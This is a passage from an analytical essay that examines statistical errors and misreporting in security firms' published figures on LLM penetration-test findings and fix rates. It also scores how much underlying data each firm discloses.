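The first error appears in Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025). The correct figure for tests is probably higher than "a third of tests". If 32% of findings were serious and only 32% of tests had a serious finding, those tests would have to average as many serious findings as the average test has findings of any severity, which is unlikely. If LLM tests averaged six findings, and tests with any serious finding averaged three serious ones (about the clustering seen at CyberCX), 64% of tests would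 have at least one serious finding.

The headline also weakens Cobalt's case. It puts the 21% next to "less than half", which refers to the 48% of all findings that clients had fixed. The fair comparison is with the 69% of serious findings they had fixed, which makes the gap 48 percentage points instead of 27.

These errors look more careless than deliberate, since a marketing department that wanted to exaggerate would have used the larger numbers. Cobalt also got both units right in its next press release on the subject, Cobalt (2025), published in June. But the CISO report, which advertises the LLM report and so probably came out around the same time or later, repeats the mistake about tests.

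The 2026 errors are more favourable to Cobalt. Joe Brinkley of Cobalt describes a "2-to-1 resolution deficit" right after giving the resolution rate as 38.4%. A two-to-one ratio would be a rate of 33.3%, which would make the improvement since the year before about 30% smaller. He adds that the open flaws are "rotting in production", although Cobalt doesn't publish how many of the applications had launched.

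The "4.5x faster" claim is the most useful to Cobalt, which sells the continuous testing it credits for the difference. The Cyentia Institute compares how likely organisations are to fix critical findings within three days, and doesn't limit the comparison to AI. Cobalt turned this into a claim about speed and about AI findings. Cyentia reports only an association between continuous programmes and faster repairs, while Cobalt writes that structure determines the gap. Companies that pay for testing all year may care more about security, and they might fix flaws just as quickly with a different kind of test.

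BreachLock makes similar mistakes, including confusing shares of findings with shares of applications. In its conclusion, it describes a "persistent rise in Critical and High-severity findings", which the published shares can't support because the firm changed what it counts between the last two editions. It also says the critical rate in cloud tests is 13 times the average for all its data, but 13 is the ratio to the rate in web tests. The cloud rate is about eight times the overall rate of 0.17% that BreachLock gives elsewhere.

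### How the errors reached the press

Most of the coverage followed the wording of whichever release or report the journalist had. Infosecurity Magazine's *Organizations Found to Address Only 21% of GenAI-Related Vulnerabilities* and SecurityBrief US repeat both errors from Cobalt's April 2025 release. SC Media kept the word "serious" in its article but dropped it from the headline. The June release and the LLM report give the units correctly, as does Breaker Rolfe's later article, *Security Gaps Plague AI Deployment as AI Adoption Accelerates* (2025).

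Some claims changed further as they were repeated. Cobalt's clients had fixed 48% of all "pentest results", a category that includes findings of every severity. Cobalt's headline called these "exploitable vulnerabilities". Infosecurity Magazine then described them as vulnerabilities "with detected exploits", which suggests that someone had already found working attacks for them. The magazine also mistook the number of Cobalt's client organisations, 2,700, for the number of tests, which was about six times as high.

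Help Net Security's *We know GenAI is risky, so why aren’t we fixing its flaws?* shows how a misleading heading can lead to misreporting. The article presents Cobalt's rates by industry as an "industry divide in LLM security", though they cover every type of test. It also names prompt injection and insecure outputs among the most common problems but doesn't mention SQL injection, so readers would have no reason to suspect that an ordinary web test might find the most frequent flaw.

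Journalists can also introduce errors. In its April 2026 release, Cobalt correctly applied the 38% resolution rate to high-risk issues, but Infosecurity Magazine later reported it as the rate for all LLM vulnerabilities.

### Whether the interest affects ratings

Errors in publicity are easy to correct once someone compares two documents. A bias in the ratings would do more damage because it would already be in the data that Cobalt sends to Cyentia. No published evidence shows whether such a bias exists.

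Testers have some reason to give high severity ratings, because a client who gets only minor findings may wonder whether the test was worth the money. This applies to web tests too, so it would widen the gap between the two only if the pressure were stronger in LLM tests. That is possible, since a firm with a new service has to convince clients that they need it.

Clients have a reason to resist inflated ratings, because a higher rating gives their developers less time to make the fix. BreachLock recommends fixing medium findings within 60 days and high ones within 14, so raising a finding from medium to high shortens the deadline by 46 days. Testers also rated the findings behind Cobalt's first 32% figure one at a time for individual clients, mostly before the firm had made the severity of LLM findings a headline. Deliberate inflation across so many reports seems unlikely, but a shared belief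 that AI flaws are especially dangerous could still raise the ratings unintentionally.

A blind test could measure this effect for conventional flaws. A firm could take its reports of SQL injection and missing access control in LLM applications, remove all mention of the language model, mix them with similar reports from web tests, and have outside experts rate them all. If the experts rated both groups alike but the firm's testers had rated the LLM group higher, the testers probably either overrated those flaws or saw extra damage that depended on the model. The test wouldn't work for prompt injection, which no one can describe without mentioning the model.

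### What outside analysts can correct

Cobalt deserves credit for giving its data to an outside analyst. The Cyentia Institute reported both units correctly in 2025, so anyone who compared its summary with Cobalt's April release could have found the error. Its analysts can also use methods that a marketing department might not, such as survival analysis for findings still open.

Cyentia doesn't control Cobalt's publicity, but it isn't a detached critic, since it lists Cobalt as its partner and the suggested citation names both as authors. Both also describe findings as "ever resolved", but the data can show only what clients had fixed by the day of the export. Ollmann of Cobalt writes that only 21% of serious LLM vulnerabilities are "ever resolved", and Cyentia uses the heading "48% Ever Resolved" for findings of all kinds.

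Besides the ratings, Cyentia can't correct for what a narrow scope left out or which applications clients chose not to submit. But its data cover nearly 3,000 organisations, some of which must have bought both LLM and web tests. Comparing the two kinds of test within the same organisation would remove many of the differences between clients, such as size, industry and general care about security, though the result would still depend on which applications each client submitted.

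BreachLock's connection to outside researchers is weaker. The firm says it has contributed data to Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study of security incidents, for three years in a row. This lets other researchers use the data, but BreachLock doesn't say that Verizon checked the AI figures or BreachLock's own report. Dozens of percentages in BreachLock's report are identical to those in its previous edition, which an outside editor would probably have noticed.

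### What an outsider would need to check the figures

An outsider could test most of the explanations for the gap with six pieces of information. The table shows whether each firm has published each one for the tests behind its LLM or AI figures.

| Information | What it would help to check | Cobalt | CyberCX | BreachLock | Kroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of LLM tests | Sampling error, clustering | No | No | Partly | Partly |
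| Number of LLM findings | Sampling error, findings per test | No | No | No | No |
| Scope of the tests | Whether narrow tests leave out minor flaws | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Rating method | Whether "serious" means the same thing | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Shares of conventional and model-specific flaws | Whether the problem is new | Partly | No | No | No |
| Age of open findings | Whether low fix rates reflect slow repairs or recent reports | Partly | No | No | No |

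If "partly" counts as half a point, Cobalt scores 2.5 out of 6 and the other three score 1 each. So Cobalt publishes more than the others, which is partly why its errors are easier to document.

Cobalt gets full marks for its rating method because it publishes the scale and the thresholds. It gets half a point for reporting types of flaw because it named the two most common conventional types in 2024 but gave no figures for them in its 2026 breakdown. It also gets half a point for reporting the age of findings because the full 2026 edition gives half-lives by type of test but not the ages of the open LLM findings.

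CyberCX gets half a point for ratings because it explains what "severe" means but not how testers decide. BreachLock gets half a point for the number of tests because the number can be estimated from a chart. Kroll also gets half a point there because its count is for a later year than its percentages. All four firms describe what their AI tests can cover, but none gives the scope of the tests it counted.

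Firms could easily publish the counts behind their LLM figures. Blaze Information Security gives its total of 3,294 confirmed vulnerabilities alongside its numbers of tests and clients, so readers can work out that it averages five findings per test. Such totals don't identify anyone, so client confidentiality is not a convincing reason to withhold them. A more likely reason is that a few dozen LLM tests would look unimpressive next to a headline total of 16,500.
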